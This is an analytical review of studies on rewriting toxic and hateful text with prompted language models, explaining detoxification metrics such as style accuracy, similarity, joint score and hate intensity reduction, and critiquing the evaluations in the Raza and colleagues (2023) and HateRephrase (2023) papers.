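# Zero-shot prompting of language models to reduce hate speech and toxicity in text: what the published studies show

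## Prompt-only detoxification and how it is scored

Text detoxification is the task of rewriting a rude, insulting or threatening text to remove those qualities while keeping its meaning. Researchers in natural language processing took it up as an alternative to deleting posts, and for some years it required a model trained for the purpose. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt it from a plain-language instruction. Prompt-only methods change only that instruction, without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the procedure by which it picks each next word.

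### Two jobs for a prompt

Researchers use "detoxification" for two different tasks, either of which can involve an instruction to avoid toxic language. In the first, someone gives the model a finished text, such as an angry comment about to be posted under a news story, and asks for an acceptable version. In the second, the model is holding a conversation, and the instruction applies to its own replies. It helps to check which task a result is about.

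The rewriting job has a source text, and a reader can lay the new version beside it and ask whether the two mean the same. The chatbot job has no such text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, collected 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages and had five language models continue each one 25 times. They scored every continuation with Perspective, a service that estimates the toxicity of a text between 0 and 1 and that Google has since decided to close. Two summary figures from that work are still in use. With $T$ for the toxicity score and $y_{ik}$ for the $k$-th continuation of opening $i$, they are the expected maximum toxicity and the toxicity probability:

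$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{k \le 25} T(y_{ik}) \qquad\qquad \text{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{k \le 25} T(y_{ik}) \ge 0.5\Big]$$

Expected maximum toxicity (EMT) is the average toxicity score of the worst of 25 continuations of each prompt. Toxicity probability (TP) is how often at least one of the 25 reaches the toxicity threshold. The 2020 version of GPT-3 had an EMT of 0.52 and a TP of 0.50 on harmless prompts.

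Neither figure compares the output with an original text, because there is no original whose meaning must be preserved. But the answer can become less useful, since a model that outputs nothing gets an excellent toxicity score. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which cleans a model's training text rather than changing the prompt, reports that the detoxified model gave shorter responses to toxic prompts and sometimes produced only the marker that ends a text. Researchers in this part of the field therefore measure other qualities alongside toxicity. *UniDetox* (2025) measures perplexity (how hard the output is for another language model to predict, with lower values for more natural text), variety of wording, and accuracy on MMLU, a multi-subject exam for language models.

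"Meaning preservation" applies directly to rewriting but only loosely to a chatbot's replies, where the closest equivalent is a relevant and helpful answer. A polite refusal is a good reply to some chatbot requests, but it fails as a rewrite of an angry comment, except perhaps when the comment has no message beyond the harm.

### Toxicity and hate speech

According to Gehman and colleagues, Perspective counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive others out of the conversation. "Only an idiot would park like that" fits this definition, even though it insults one driver and has nothing to do with any group.

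Hate speech targets people as members of a group. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page describes it as communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, nationality, race, gender or another part of their identity. The page adds that international law has no universal definition of hate speech. "I would never rent a flat to people from that country" fits the UN description, although none of its words is offensive by itself.

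The sentence about parking can be rewritten without "idiot" as "That is a terrible way to park," which keeps the complaint. The sentence about the flat has no offensive word to remove, because the prejudice is in its meaning.

This mismatch also appears in datasets. In *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025*, Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) report that while preparing Italian data for TextDetox, a yearly contest, they found that some text labelled hateful was not labelled toxic, and vice versa. The contest mostly avoids the problem by limiting its scope. According to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which describes one entry, the rules cover only explicitly obscene or offensive wording with some neutral content behind it, and exclude sarcasm and coded hate speech. A high score in the contest therefore doesn't show how a system would handle the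 sentence about the flat.

Gehman and colleagues warned that toxicity classifiers rely too heavily on swear words and slurs, and that they overrate the toxicity of harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". A "non-toxic" rating for politely worded prejudice is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and learned prompts

A zero-shot prompt is an instruction without worked examples. In *GPT-DETOX*, Pesaranghader, Verma and Bharadwaj (2024) told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rephrase a sentence by replacing only the offensive, harmful and swear words. Their few-shot prompts also included one to ten examples before the new sentence, each a toxic sentence followed by a neutral version that a person had written. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, but the examples provide information that the instruction lacks, such as how much of a sentence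 to change, and someone has to write them first.

Some authors use "zero-shot" more loosely. Agarwal, Chen and Sastry (2023) describe all their experiments in *HateRephrase* as being in a "zero-shot setting", apparently because they trained no model on their data, but two of their four prompts contain three worked examples each. Only the other two are zero-shot in the stricter sense.

A "soft" prompt is a different thing altogether, despite the name. A language model begins by turning each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an ordinary prompt can only use the embeddings that belong to real tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped that restriction. They placed a block of free vectors $P$ in front of the input $X$ and searched for the values that make the desired output $Y$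 most probable, while the model's own weights $\theta$ stayed frozen:

$$\max_{P}\; \log \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\big(Y \mid [P; X]\big)$$

The search for a soft prompt uses backpropagation over labelled examples, the usual way to train a neural network. For the version of Google's T5 model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt five tokens long has only 20,480 numbers to adjust. This is still training, though, and the resulting vectors do not correspond to words that anyone could type.

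This matters for one result that is easy to misread. He, Zannettou and colleagues (2023), in *You Only Prompt Once*, report that "prompt learning" lowered the average toxicity of a set of comments from 0.775 to 0.213, by Perspective's scoring. They did not get there by asking a model to be polite. They took 9,551 toxic sentences with human rewrites from the ParaDetox dataset, ran five passes of training to fit a learned prefix for T5-large, and tested on 2,388 further sentences. (The prefix method they chose adds trainable vectors at every layer of the network, so it has more to adjust than the method of Lester and colleagues.)

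On the same test, a fully retrained model scored 0.180 for toxicity and the human rewrites scored 0.166. The learned prefix stayed closer to the source, with a similarity of 0.916 against 0.862 for the retrained model. Some of that similarity came from copying. Of the 88 outputs that still had a toxicity above 0.7, 52 repeated the input word for word. The result is quite good for training that takes little compute, but it isn't evidence about zero-shot prompts, because the system had seen thousands of solved examples.

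### Learning from pairs: the ParaDetox data

Before prompting, the strongest rewriting systems learned from sentence pairs. Researchers take a pretrained model that reads one sentence and writes another, such as BART, and show it thousands of toxic sentences, each with a neutral version. They adjust its weights until it produces the neutral version unaided, a process called fine-tuning. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) reports that models trained this way beat earlier ones trained on unpaired collections of toxic and clean text. Masud, Bedi and colleagues (2022), in *Proactively Reducing the Hate Intensity of Online Posts via Hate Speech Normalization*, used this method on 3,027 hateful posts, each paired with a milder version written by a person. They aimed to bring a post from above 5 on a ten-point scale of hate intensity down to 5 or less, a less ambitious goal than detoxification. One of their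 reference rewrites turns a call to hang or shoot an immigrant into a call to punish the same person. More recently, *Text Detoxification* (2025) describes a trained rewriter that needs only a fifth of the annotated pairs.

The pairs that most of this research relies on come from Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *ParaDetox*. They drew 7,000 toxic sentences from each of three sources (Reddit, Twitter and a public set of toxic comments from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective) and put three tasks to paid crowd workers:

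1. Reword this text to take out the offence while keeping what it means.
2. Do these two sentences mean the same?
3. Does this text contain offences or swear words?

Three workers attempted each rewrite. Workers who couldn't do it could choose "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason, for example that removing the offence would change the meaning. They were paid for that answer only if at least one other worker agreed. Other workers then answered the second and third questions about each rewrite, which entered the dataset and earned its writer a payment only if it passed both. Of the 21,000 sentences, 12,610 received at least one accepted rewrite. The full dataset contains 20,437 rewrites and cost $811.55. The team set aside 671 pairs for testing and checked them by hand.

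Logacheva and colleagues deliberately excluded sentences that workers marked "can't rewrite", such as "I've finally understood that wiki is nothing but a bunch of American racists", because their content is offensive as well as their wording. The remaining sentences were chosen because their meaning can be kept when the insult is removed. The workers also edited lightly, making 1.36 changes per sentence on average, and many of the changes in the Reddit and Twitter material simply deleted or replaced a common swear word. High scores on ParaDetox are therefore evidence that a method can clean up wording, but much weaker evidence about how well it handles hate speech.

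### The scores

Four metrics recur in nearly every study of rewriting, and a fifth recurs in the work on hateful posts. Here $x_i$ is a toxic source text, $y_i$ is the system's output for that text, and $n$ is the number of texts.

$$\text{STA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \text{STA}_i, \qquad \text{STA}_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if a classifier labels } y_i \text{ non-toxic}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

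$$\text{SIM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \text{SIM}_i, \qquad \text{SIM}_i = \cos\big(e(x_i), e(y_i)\big) = \frac{e(x_i)\cdot e(y_i)}{\lVert e(x_i)\rVert\,\lVert e(y_i)\rVert}$$

$$\text{FL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \text{FL}_i, \qquad \text{FL}_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if a classifier labels } y_i \text{ acceptable English}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \text{STA}_i \cdot \text{SIM}_i \cdot \text{FL}_i$$

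$$\text{HIR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \big(T(x_i) - T(y_i)\big)$$

STA (style accuracy) is the share of outputs that pass as non-toxic. For SIM (similarity), a separate model turns the input and output sentences into vectors $e(\cdot)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Logacheva and colleagues used a model trained to place the vectors of paraphrases close together, so a value near 1 is meant to indicate nearly the same meaning. FL (fluency) comes from a classifier trained on sentences whose grammar people had judged. J is the joint score that combines these three measures.

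The name hate intensity reduction (HIR) comes from Masud and colleagues, who trained a model to rate hatred from 1 to 10. Agarwal and colleagues redefined HIR as the drop in Perspective's toxicity score from source to rewrite. This is the version used above, and it measures rudeness more than hatred.

Some studies also use BLEU or an LLM judge. BLEU counts the word sequences that an output shares with a human reference rewrite. It is a poor guide in this field because the human rewrites change so little of the input. On ParaDetox, returning the toxic input unchanged scores 53.86 out of 100, higher than several serious systems. An LLM judge is a language model that grades outputs against written criteria in place of people.

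The way J is calculated also varies. The 2025 contest still multiplied the scores for non-toxicity, similarity and fluency, but used the human rewrite in calculating each one. Under the rules that Dementieva and colleagues set out, an output more toxic than its source gets zero for non-toxicity, and one less toxic than the human rewrite gets full marks. Similarity is a weighted sum of closeness to the source and closeness to the human rewrite, and the fluency score comes from a model built to grade translations. J scores from the contest are therefore not directly comparable with those from the 2022 paper.

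### Three systems and one rude sentence

An invented example, with made-up numbers of a realistic size, shows how the scores work together. The source sentence, "This idiot of a mayor has closed the library again", has a toxicity of 0.90. One system copies it, one politely declines to rewrite it, and one rewrites it.

| Output | Toxicity | STA | SIM | FL | Plain average of the three | J | HIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
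| "This idiot of a mayor has closed the library again." | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 0.02 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| "The mayor has made the mistake of closing the library again." | 0.08 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The copy scores perfectly on SIM and FL, so its failure shows only in STA and HIR. The refusal scores perfectly on STA and FL and has the highest HIR of the three, and only its SIM score reveals the failure. A study that reported only the fall in toxicity would rank the system that refuses above the one that rewrites the text. A fourth program that deleted the insult would fail on FL, because its output, "This of a mayor has closed the library again", would be non-toxic and close to the source but ungrammatical.

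The plain average gives the copy 0.67 and the refusal 0.70, fairly high scores even though neither does the task. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because a zero on any factor makes the product zero. The refusal gets a J of 0.10 only because SIM is continuous and rarely reaches zero.

The published baselines on ParaDetox show a similar pattern. Copying every input gives an STA of 0.02, a SIM of 1.0, an FL of 0.91 and a J of 0.02. The baseline closest to the refusal is DRG-Retrieve, an older system that returns an existing non-toxic sentence on a similar subject. It has an STA of 0.97 and an FL of 0.86, but a SIM of only 0.36 and a J of 0.31. Deleting swear words gives an FL of 0.64 and a J of 0.46. The fine-tuned BART has a J of 0.68, compared with 0.01 for the same model without the extra training.

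The three scores must be multiplied for each text before averaging. Suppose a system copies half its inputs and refuses the other half, so it rewrites nothing. Its average STA is 0.5, its average SIM is 0.55 and its average FL is 1, and multiplying these averages gives about 0.28. Multiplying text by text gives 0 for each copy and 0.10 for each refusal, so J is 0.05.

*Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020), which proposed the per-text formula, demonstrated the problem on real data. The task was to convert English between informal and formal styles. A dummy program copied 40% of its inputs and answered the rest with random sentences in the target style. Averaging each score first and then taking the geometric mean of the averages, as some earlier papers had done, gave the dummy 58.9, narrowly ahead of two published systems at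 58.7 and 58.5. With the per-text J, the dummy scored 7.3 and the published systems scored 20.0 and 18.6.

J inherits any flaws in its parts, including SIM, the part that bears on meaning. The human rewrites in the ParaDetox test set have a SIM of only 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the fine-tuned BART. This is probably because removing an insult also moves the sentence's vector, and SIM cannot distinguish the loss of an insult from the loss of a claim. In the example above, "The mayor has closed the library again" might score higher than the rewrite in the table because it shares more words with the source, even though it drops the writer's disapproval entirely. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) describes the difficulty as a choice between a narrow edit around the offensive words, which may leave the harmful claim in place, and a free rewrite, which may distort the writer's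 position.

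## A hate speech detector with a prompted rewriter (Raza and colleagues, 2023)

In *Mitigating Bias in Conversations*, Raza, Ding and Pandya (2023) used a classifier to find hateful sentences and a language model to rewrite only those. They report that a zero-shot prompt did nearly as well as a prompt with ten examples. The published numbers don't establish this, mainly because it is unclear what they measure.

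### The pipeline and its data

The detector is BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classify text. It estimates the probability that a sentence is hate speech. Raza and colleagues trained it on labelled examples, so this half of the system does not rely on prompting alone. When BERT flags a sentence, the system adds a debiasing prompt, with or without worked examples, and a generative model rewrites the sentence. The system leaves other sentences unchanged.

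The paper doesn't make clear which generative model did the rewriting. The method description names OPT and expands it as "OpenAI's Pre-trained Transformer", although OPT is a family of models from Meta. But the experimental settings name GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million weights. The largest OPT model has over a thousand times as many. Neither company had trained these models to follow instructions the way chatbots do. The conclusion lists "the need for fine-tuning of the language model" among the limitations, so the rewriter may have had some fine-tuning.

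The sentences come from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The paper cites a different dataset, of Twitter posts about the 2020 US election, but the counts match those in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018). De Gibert and colleagues labelled 10,568 sentences from posts written between 2002 and 2017. After they removed very short and very long sentences, 9,916 remained: 1,119 hateful, 8,537 not hateful, and 260 in two minor categories.

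De Gibert and colleagues counted a sentence as hateful only if it deliberately attacked a group because of the group's identity. A slur alone or an insult to one person did not count. Many of the hateful sentences are therefore hard to rewrite, for the same reason as the earlier flat-rental example. One calls Islam a crude religion that appeals to crude people such as Arabs. A rewriter can replace "crude" with a milder word, but the point of the sentence is still to attack Arabs.

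Others don't name their target. One says that "they" now just need to feed, educate and police themselves, and only the surrounding thread shows that "they" are people of African origin. The annotators could open earlier posts in a thread, and did so for 22.7% of the hateful sentences and 8% of the others. The 2023 pipeline apparently handled one sentence at a time. Without the thread, a rewriter can't identify whom the sentence about "they" attacks, so it has no basis for choosing what to remove.

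### The detector's score

Raza and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.95 for their detector, ahead of 0.92 for the best alternative they tried. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that really are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful sentences that the detector flags). They also publish a breakdown for a sample of 100 sentences. The detector correctly flagged 45 hateful sentences and missed 15. It correctly passed 35 harmless sentences and wrongly flagged 5. This gives:

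$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{45+35}{100} = 0.80 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{45}{45+5} = 0.90 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{45}{45+15} = 0.75$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.75}{0.90 + 0.75} \approx 0.82$$

The size of the sample can't explain the gap, though the authors caution that 100 sentences may not be representative. Their introduction also gives 95% as the detector's accuracy, and a detector that accurate would make about 5 mistakes in 100 randomly chosen sentences. The chance of it making 20 or more is below one in a million.

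Other results on the same forum data also support the lower figure. MacAvaney, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Hate speech detection*, trained BERT on an equal mix of hateful and harmless Stormfront sentences. Its accuracy and its F1 averaged over the two classes were both 0.82. A score of 0.95 would be surprising even for a person, since de Gibert's annotators agreed on only about 91% of the labels.

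The way Raza and colleagues balanced the two classes may have inflated the score. They discarded some harmless sentences and then duplicated hateful ones. If they did this before setting test sentences aside, copies of the same sentence could have ended up in both the training and the test data. They don't describe how they divided the data, so this is only a guess.

The detector's mistakes affect which sentences get rewritten. If the error rates in the sample of 100 held for all 9,656 sentences in the two main classes, the detector would send about 839 hateful sentences to the rewriter and miss 280. It would also send about 1,067 harmless sentences, so more than half of the sentences sent to the rewriter would need no change.

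### The scores for rewriting

Raza and colleagues report a "debiasing" F1 for the rewriter of 0.86 with a zero-shot prompt, 0.88 with five examples and 0.89 with ten. F1 measures how well a system sorts items into categories, and calculating it requires a correct label for each item. They don't explain how they applied it to rewritten text.

They may have run the detector on the rewrites and counted each one it classified as harmless as a success. The score would then be similar to style accuracy (STA), measured with the pipeline's own classifier. Or they may have retrained the detector on the rewritten data and measured how well it classified sentences, in which case the score would describe the classifier's performance. Neither score would show whether the rewrites kept any of the original content.

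It is also uncertain whether examples help, because the three scores have standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03, about as large as the gap between the zero-shot prompt and the one with ten examples.

A second set of results compares a classifier's performance on the original data and on the debiased data:

| Measure | Original data | Debiased data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hate speech detection accuracy" | 85% | 83% |
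| False positive rate (harmless sentences flagged) | 20% | 12% |
| False negative rate (hateful sentences missed) | 15% | 17% |
| "Bias score" | 65% | 35% |

The figures in the first row are probably recall, not accuracy, because both equal 100% minus the false negative rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 20% of harmless sentences and misses 15% of hateful ones has an accuracy between 80% and 85%, depending on the mix, and reaches 85% only if the test contains no harmless sentences. Raza and colleagues describe a slight loss of accuracy as a drawback of debiasing, but if the test had equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, the error rates in the table imply that accuracy rose from 82.5% to 85.5%.

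The bias score is the paper's main evidence that debiasing worked, but Raza and colleagues describe it in two incompatible ways. In the text, it is the classifier's rating of how hateful each sentence is, before and after rewriting. In the note under the table, it is the classifier's tendency to mistake harmless speech for hate speech. This tendency is normally called the false positive rate, which the same table lists as 20% and 12%.

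Another problem is that Raza and colleagues calculated the first bias score after training a classifier on the original data, and the second after training it on the debiased data. Some or all of the fall from 65% to 35% could therefore come from the change in the classifier, even if the rewrites were no less hateful than their sources.

It is also unclear which sentences they used for the second test. If they used the rewrites, the 83% detection rate is a poor result, because the classifier still flagged most of the supposedly debiased sentences as hateful. If they used original forum sentences, the table measures how well rewritten text works as training data for a detector. That is worth studying, but it doesn't show whether a website's rewritten comments are acceptable.

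Raza and colleagues write that adjusting the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, helps to reduce bias while "preserving the overall meaning" of the input, but they did not measure whether meaning was preserved. They report no similarity score or human comparison of sources with rewrites, and the paper contains no sample rewrites. The introduction also mentions a notable reduction in negative sentiment, but the results include no sentiment score.

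### What was missing, and the group's later work

To support its claims, the study needed to identify the model and the prompt, and to print a representative sample of sentences beside their rewrites. It should have used the same classifier, preferably not the pipeline's own, to score every sentence before and after rewriting. It also needed to measure fluency and similarity, and to have people compare both versions and judge whether the rewrite kept the writer's point. It should have counted copied inputs, refusals and needless rewrites of harmless sentences separately.

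Weak evaluation is common in this field. Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues reviewed how researchers test systems that change the style of a text in *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*. They found that researchers used inconsistent methods and had checked few automatic scores against human judgement. Still, Agarwal and colleagues did measure similarity of meaning in their 2023 study of hateful posts.

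Raza's later papers fill some of these gaps, though most of them study models fine-tuned for the task and use prompting as a baseline. *Developing Safe and Responsible Large Language Model* (Raza, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2024) bears most directly on zero-shot prompts. The researchers rewrote biased and toxic texts from news sites and social media, and measured "knowledge retention" by having GPT-4 judge whether the rewrites kept the original facts.

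| Method | Share flagged as unsafe | Knowledge retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original texts | 57.82% | not applicable |
| Zero-shot prompt | 21.14% | 64.32% |
| Prompt with two examples | 13.05% | 72.25% |
| Prompt with five examples | 12.54% | 73.89% |
| Learned prefix | 10.02% | 82.10% |
| Fine-tuned model | 5.92% | 90.18% |

Here the zero-shot prompt clearly did worst, both at removing unsafe content and at keeping information. But the middle column is unreliable. According to the paper, the prompted model was Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, and the scores came from OpenAI's moderation tool. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 5.50% for the same model with two examples on the same test set, and 5.40% for its fine-tuned version. The 13.05% figure also appears there, but as the Perspective score of an older model, Llama 2. The authors seem to have mixed up models and measures,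 and fine-tuning may have removed almost no more unsafe content than prompting with two examples. The retention figures appear only once, so they can't be cross-checked.

Raza, Rahman and Zhang (2024) also found in *BEADs* that fine-tuned models kept more of the source than prompted ones. On faithfulness, another score that GPT-4 assigned, Mistral-7B got 76.58% with two examples in the prompt and 80.45% after fine-tuning. They did not test a zero-shot prompt for rewriting.

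Results were more mixed when Raza, Raval and Chatrath (2024) fine-tuned the same model on a different set of rewrites in *MBIAS*. With a two-example prompt, the original model left bias in 6.63% of texts and scored 82.32% on knowledge retention. The fine-tuned model left bias in more texts (9.49%) but scored higher on retention (88.46%). They acknowledge that their retention measures were designed for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents.

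They also asked three people to rate 200 rewrites from the fine-tuned model, and some of the published ratings are hard to accept. The model rewrote "Women just aren't good at science" to say that women may face challenges in science but have made significant contributions to it. This nearly reverses the original claim, yet the raters gave it 4.9 out of 5 for content retention. Another input called a politician and his Senate majority a "useless sack of crap", which the model changed to say that they were not contributing effectively to the Senate. That rewrite removes only the abuse, but it scored lower for retention, at 4.4.

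The training data has the same problem. In one pair that Raza and colleagues present as preserving the original intent, a sentence about migrants sending most of their earnings home becomes "Migrants contribute to economic diversity." A model trained on such pairs learns to replace a claim with a more agreeable one. This may be the best way to handle a prejudiced claim, but it makes a high retention score weak evidence that the rewrite kept the writer's meaning.

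The group's newest tool, described in *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026), again combines detection with rewriting. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models to mark biased phrases, explain each choice and write a neutral version. They tested the models on 175 biased and 175 unbiased samples from news media, using the language model GPT-4o mini as the judge. The models removed 57.5% and 60.6% of the bias and scored 4.09 and 4.18 out of 5 for fidelity to the source. They also scored 3.97 and 4.44 out of 5 for avoiding edits to text that needed no rewriting, which the 2023 study did not measure. The paper reports no human ratings of the rewrites.

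## Rewriting hateful posts with four prompts (HateRephrase, 2023)

Agarwal and colleagues used four different prompts to ask four language models for acceptable versions of the same 3,027 hateful posts. Unlike Raza and colleagues, they printed their prompts in full, identified the models and measured how close each output came to a human rewrite. GPT-3.5 did best. On the study's main score, it did slightly better with an instruction and a definition of hate speech than with worked examples. But that score doesn't measure whether a rewrite softens the original opinion or reverses it. The paper prints GPT-3.5's answers to all four prompts for only one post, and there both zero-shot prompts produced something close to the opposite of the original opinion.

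### The posts and their human rewrites

The posts come from the hate speech normalisation dataset of Masud and colleagues, who started with 4,423 hateful posts from six earlier collections, including the Stormfront sentences discussed above. Two annotators rated the hatred in each post from 1 to 10 and marked the hateful phrases, and a third settled disagreements. The scale places posts that call for violence or promote hate crime at 8 to 10, and posts that rely on dark humour or implied hatred at 1 to 3.

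Masud and colleagues then set aside 1,396 posts because the annotators found no hateful phrase to mark or because the hatred was too mild. The remaining 3,027 are overtly hateful, so results on them are weak evidence about politely worded prejudice like the flat-rental sentence.

The human rewrites change only the marked phrases, about two per post, and can leave some of the hatred in place. In one post, the writer demands in capital letters that someone build "that wall". The rewrite, "Ask them to leave the nation", still expresses a wish for the migrants to go, but the annotators rated it 4, compared with 8 for the original.

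Masud and colleagues share the dataset only with researchers who request it, because they worry that people could misuse normalised hate speech without the platforms knowing. Any successful rewriter of hateful posts raises the same concern, since moderators may find a prejudiced message harder to catch in milder words.

### The four prompts

Three of the four models were open. Meta's LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2-chat each had 7 billion weights, but only LLaMA-2-chat had been trained to follow instructions. Vicuna was a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights that other researchers had fine-tuned on conversations shared by chatbot users. The fourth model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores below show how models available in 2023 performed. For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues also ran the BART model that Logacheva and colleagues had fine-tuned on ParaDetox.

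The first prompt is an instruction to turn hate speech into non-hate speech by changing only the hateful parts, without altering the meaning. If the model can't do this, it should just make the text less intense. This fallback is sensible for a text whose meaning is itself harmful, because the model has an alternative to refusing or inventing a new message. However, an output can follow the instruction and still be hateful. Unlike the ParaDetox workers, the model had no "can't rewrite" option.

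The second prompt precedes the same instruction with a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abusive or threatening language that expresses prejudice on grounds such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Only the first two prompts are zero-shot.

The third prompt drops the definition and adds three hateful posts with their rewrites. All three concern Muslims or Islam, although the dataset also contains attacks on women and immigrants. In one, the writer asks why people who love Sharia law don't go and live in a Muslim country, and the rewrite changes this to "another country". In another, the rewrite replaces "Islam=evil" with a complaint about "Some Muslims who misinterpret their scriptures" but keeps the claim that they are invading. A model that imitates these examples will produce rewrites that are still hostile but target fewer people.

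The fourth prompt adds a note to each example, listing the hateful phrases and stating that nothing else will be changed. Agarwal and colleagues call this a chain-of-thought prompt, a term that normally means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. But the prompt ends with an instruction to answer directly "without giving any thought". The examples contain some reasoning, but the model wrote none of its own, so this prompt's results don't test whether reasoning helps.

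### The hybrid score

The study's main score combines HIR, the fall in toxicity, with similarity, which here compares the output with the human rewrite instead of the original post. For post $i$, the hybrid score is:

$$H_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{HIR}_i + \text{SIM}_i}{2} & \text{if } \text{HIR}_i > 0.2 \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } \text{HIR}_i \le 0.2 \end{cases}$$

Agarwal and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.2 after looking at how HIR was distributed across the outputs. They count any output that scores 0.2 or lower as a complete failure, no matter how similar it is to the human rewrite.

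Two invented posts illustrate the effect. A model rewrites the first, reducing its toxicity from 0.80 to 0.25, and the result has a similarity of 0.65 to the original. It barely edits the second, reducing its toxicity from 0.45 to 0.27, with a similarity of 0.90.

$$H_1 = \frac{0.55 + 0.65}{2} = 0.60 \qquad\qquad \text{HIR}_2 = 0.18 \le 0.2 \;\Rightarrow\; H_2 = 0$$

The model's average hybrid score over the two posts is 0.30. Without the cut-off, the second post would have scored 0.54 and the average would have been 0.57.

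The cut-off deals with copying, but it also means that a post with a starting toxicity of 0.2 or less can never get any credit, because its toxicity can't fall far enough. A good rewrite of a politely worded but prejudiced post could therefore count as a failure.

Refusals are a bigger problem for the hybrid score. Suppose the model had refused to rewrite the first post and had apologized instead, and the apology had a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.10. Its hybrid score would be (0.78 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.44, but its joint score J would be only about 0.10.

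### What the automatic scores show

These are the hybrid scores for each model and prompt. The fine-tuned BART, which needs no prompt, scored 0.297.

| Model | Instruction only | Instruction and definition | Three examples | Examples with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.220 | 0.210 |
| LLaMA-2-chat | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.297 | 0.276 |
| Vicuna | 0.240 | 0.264 | 0.251 | 0.218 |
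| GPT-3.5 | 0.439 | 0.451 | 0.441 | 0.409 |

Only GPT-3.5 clearly beat BART, and it did so with every prompt. LLaMA-2-chat tied with BART when given examples, but the tie is meaningless for reasons explained below.

Agarwal and colleagues write in their abstract that the prompt with examples works best, but for GPT-3.5 the zero-shot prompt with a definition scored higher, at 0.451 against 0.441. That prompt was also the best for Vicuna. The gap for GPT-3.5 is tiny and could easily vanish in a second run, since the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.7. They report no margins of error.

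 In the body of the paper they conclude, more accurately, that the choice of prompt made no major difference to GPT-3.5.

The separate scores show what the examples did to the other models:

| System and prompt | Similarity to human rewrite | HIR | Style accuracy | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART trained on ParaDetox | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-1, instruction only | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
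| LLaMA-1, three examples | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-2-chat, instruction only | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-2-chat, three examples | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Vicuna, instruction and definition | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Vicuna, three examples | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction only | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction and definition | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
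| GPT-3.5, three examples | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5, examples with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

With examples in the prompt, all three open models produced text that was less toxic but much less similar to the human rewrites. For GPT-3.5, similarity hardly changed. The open models' results are hard to reconcile with the abstract, which says the examples kept the meaning close to the original.

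BART's rewrites have the highest similarity to the human ones partly because BART often changed almost nothing. It rewrote a warning about the "islamic menace" by replacing "menace" with "threat". The human rewrites also leave most of each post unchanged, so a system that edits too little still scores well on similarity.

Agarwal and colleagues print examples of failed rewrites but no failure rates. It is possible to work out a minimum from their figures, because they also publish the average of HIR and similarity without the cut-off. For GPT-3.5 with a definition, that average is 0.537, which is 0.086 above the hybrid score. The whole difference comes from outputs that failed the cut-off, and each of those can have contributed at most (0.2 + 1) / 2 = 0.6. The share of failures $f$ is therefore at least:

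$$f \ge \frac{0.537 - 0.451}{0.6} \approx 0.14$$

So at least 14% of GPT-3.5's outputs failed with its best prompt. The same calculation gives at least 29% for Vicuna with that prompt and at least 35% for BART. The true rates are probably higher, since few failed outputs will have matched the human rewrite perfectly.

### The human ratings

Two annotators also rated 30 outputs from each of four systems, without knowing which system produced each one. They scored hate reduction, relevance to the original post and hallucination (information not in the post), each from 1 to 5. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

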